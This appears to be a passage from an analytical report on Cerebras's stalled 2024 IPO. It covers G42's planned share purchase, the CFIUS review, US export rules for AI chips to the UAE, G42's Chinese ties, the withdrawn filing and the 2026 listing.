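G42 could still use hardware that stayed in the United States. An engineer in Abu Dhabi could log in to a cluster in California, train a model and download the result. The bureau had long treated renting computing power as a service, not as an export of the equipment. G42 was also in a stronger position than a renter because it owned the machines and could decide what work they did.

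Cerebras had some oversight because it operated some of G42's systems. Its August 2024 draft listed its own data centres in California and one in Texas that it managed for an unnamed customer. But if G42 brought in other buyers under the May 2024 purchase agreement, G42 or its affiliates would run the machines. Cerebras also warned that it might not know, or be able to control, how customers used the AI models it had helped to train. Its cloud service had controls to stop unauthorised dealings with embargoed or sanctioned countries, which did not include the UAE.

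Remote use of a machine in the United States is easier to stop than use of one abroad. American authorities can inspect a cluster in California or order its operator to shut it down, and nobody can quietly ship it on to China. The authorities have much less control over a finished model, which its owner can copy to any country.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Some would also have had to tell the Secretary of Commerce when a foreign customer used their service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. As Cerebras summarised it, the proposal would not have required a licence for each training run.

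Cerebras was unsure whether the proposed rule would apply to its business. G42's clusters didn't clearly fit the proposal, which was mainly about customers who rent machines, because G42 owned its machines and paid Cerebras to operate them. The reporting requirement rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule.

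### American chip policy after the filing

US policy towards the UAE tightened briefly and then loosened. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped how much AI computing power most countries, including the UAE, could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. That week Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI data-centre campus that G42 would build there.

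In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of American chips to G42 itself, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Two years earlier, officials had been pressing G42 to give up Chinese suppliers. The approval made it less likely that Cerebras would be refused a licence for the CS-3 because the buyer was G42, though it did not by itself grant that licence or give the UAE a general exemption.

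### The notice to CFIUS

Cerebras and G42 had voluntarily notified CFIUS of the share purchase. They later amended the notice to say that the shares would be non-voting, which they argued put the purchase outside the committee's authority. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice, according to XM's *Cerebras likely to postpone IPO due to CFIUS review delay*, which drew on the prospectus. Companies need the committee's agreement to withdraw a notice, and CFIUS had not yet agreed when Cerebras filed publicly.

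The argument had a sound basis. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since a 2018 change in the law, it can also review some smaller investments in companies that make critical technologies. That category includes many export-controlled products, so it probably included Cerebras's. But CFIUS can review these smaller investments only if the investor gains a board seat, access to confidential technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology beyond its shareholder votes. None of the seven directors listed in the August draft came from G42, and Cerebras disclosed no right for G42 to appoint one.

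The weak point was that G42 could convert its Class N shares into voting stock after 31 July 2025. When an investor holds a right that converts into shares later, CFIUS regulations require the committee to consider how soon the conversion could happen, whether the investor controls it, and whether the size of the eventual stake is already known. This rule may not have applied directly, because Class N stock already consisted of shares. By the same reasoning, though, the case for review was strong, because G42 could choose to convert within months and the number of voting shares it would receive was known.

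In the 2024 *Risk Factors*, Cerebras warned that CFIUS might disagree and claim jurisdiction, that the committee or the President might then block the purchase, and that the uncertainty could depress the share price.

### Six months of waiting

Cerebras was expected to list in mid-October 2024, but early that month Reuters reported that the review would probably delay the listing, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*. CFIUS normally has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, starting only when it accepts a notice. A case that was open in September would ordinarily have ended around the turn of the year, though companies often withdraw and refile to gain time.

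The CFIUS review was still open on 25 March 2025. Cerebras executives were waiting for the new administration to fill key posts, according to five unnamed sources in a Reuters report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025). They still expected approval and intended to list once they had it, according to three people familiar with their thinking cited in CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). If the appointments were the main obstacle, part of the delay had little to do with G42.

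Six days later Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). The company thanked the leaders of G42 and the UAE for supporting US-based AI companies, NBC Miami reported.

Press accounts differed on what this meant legally. Newsio later described it as clearance from CFIUS. According to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, non-voting shares made clearance unnecessary. The difference matters because formal clearance generally protects a deal from a second review, while a withdrawn notice does not. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and Cerebras's wording fits either account.

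The announcement left G42 two weeks to buy the shares before its deadline of 15 April. G42 almost certainly never received them, so the length of the review cannot fully explain why the purchase failed. The companies may have dropped it to settle the case, or for commercial reasons once the shares were worth far more than $14.66. Cerebras kept the non-voting Class N shares, and in March 2026 it promised Amazon Web Services a warrant for up to 2.7 million of them at $100 each, according to the 2026 *Risk Factors*.

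### G42's Chinese connections

American officials feared that G42 could pass advanced technology to China. Before Microsoft's investment in April 2024, G42 had close ties with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company that the United States placed under trade restrictions in 2019. G42 also held stakes in other Chinese technology firms.

G42's best-known critic was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China. In January 2024 he asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. He later said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies," according to NBC Miami's report on the Cerebras review. In July 2024 two other Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before the company's partnership with Microsoft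 went further.

These statements were about G42 in general or its deal with Microsoft. All of them came before Cerebras's public filing, and Gallagher had left Congress five months before that filing. The accounts of the Cerebras review relied on the prospectus and unnamed people, so they do not establish whether any particular official opposed this share purchase. CFIUS proceedings are secret, so an official could have opposed it without the public knowing.

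G42 responded by changing its suppliers and investments. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later, G42 said its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. According to CP24, G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national-security agreement with the United States to get the Microsoft investment cleared.

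Much of this evidence came from G42 or from partners with money at stake, and selling shares in Chinese companies does not end every working relationship with them. The Commerce Department's approval in November 2025 is stronger evidence, since the government had reason to check before allowing the exports. But the administration wanted to sell American AI equipment in the Gulf, so the approval is better evidence of a change in policy than of G42's conduct.

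The share purchase was also probably less sensitive than G42's access to Cerebras's processors. A shareholder without votes or a board seat would have learned little about how the processors work. G42 already owned large clusters of them, which it used to train its own models, and it would have kept them even if the share purchase had been blocked.

### Why Cerebras withdrew its first filing

Cerebras did not go public when the review ended. According to the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital (2025), the company never updated its prospectus after September 2024. By the autumn of 2025, its published results were more than a year old.

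On 30 September 2025 Cerebras announced that it had raised $1.1 billion privately, in a round led by Fidelity Management & Research and Atreides Management (Srivastava, 2025, *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw its highly anticipated US listing*). The investors valued the company at $8.1 billion including the new money, or $7.0 billion without it. The lower figure matched the bottom of the range Bloomberg had reported for the 2024 listing, so a year of growth had not raised its valuation much. The round still brought in more than the $800 million that Renaissance Capital had estimated for the public offering, and more than three times what G42 had promised to pay for its shares.

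Chief executive Andrew Feldman said at the time that the funding would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Law. On 3 October, three days after announcing the round, Cerebras asked the SEC to withdraw the registration. In the request, the company stated only that it did not intend to carry out the offering "at this time", according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025).

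Feldman gave a fuller reason a few days later. The business had improved and changed since 2024, and he wanted a prospectus with current finances and strategy, according to Motilal Oswal's *Cerebras CEO explains IPO withdrawal, reaffirms public listing plans* (2025). This is plausible, since Cerebras had moved from selling systems towards running AI models for customers in its own cloud, while the old prospectus described a company that earned most of its revenue from hardware sales to G42. But companies routinely amend a registration when their figures go out of date, so the need for new figures does not fully explain the withdrawal.

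A US government shutdown began two days before the withdrawal and, according to Newsio, left the SEC with a small staff. The shutdown could have delayed an October listing, but it cannot explain why Cerebras did not update its filing for six months after March. Weak demand for new shares is also an unlikely explanation, because Srivastava found that American listings were picking up and drawing strong investor interest.

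The private round is a more convincing explanation, despite Feldman's remark. With $1.1 billion in hand, Cerebras could wait until it had results that depended less on G42. CFIUS had finished its review six months earlier and was no longer delaying the listing. But the review had made the company miss its first chance to list, and the figures in the prospectus became dated in the meantime.

### The 2026 listing

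Cerebras tried again to go public within months. By March 2026 it had filed confidentially for an offering that might raise about $2 billion, according to people familiar with the plan, and it filed publicly on 17 April, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) reported. That May it sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion before the banks' fees, according to its final prospectus. The banks also used their option to buy another 4.5 million shares, which brought the total to $6.4 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Cerebras Systems $6.4 billion IPO*.

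That was about eight times the sum Renaissance Capital had estimated for the 2024 offering. The delay turned out to be very profitable for Cerebras and its existing shareholders. Much of the gain came from the OpenAI contract and investors' growing demand for AI companies, neither of which they could have counted on during the review.

The UAE remained a risk for the new investors. In 2024 Cerebras had warned about changes in laws applying to G42 "or the regions in which it operates". In the 2026 *Risk Factors* it named the UAE, and warned that changes in the laws applying to that country, G42, MBZUAI or OpenAI would harm its business. It added that these customers might become unable to buy its products for reasons outside their control. A refused export licence would be one such reason.

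G42 and MBZUAI together supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, so a change in American policy towards Abu Dhabi could still have affected most of the company's existing sales. It is harder to tell how much of that business depended on export licences, because machines billed to Abu Dhabi may be installed in California.
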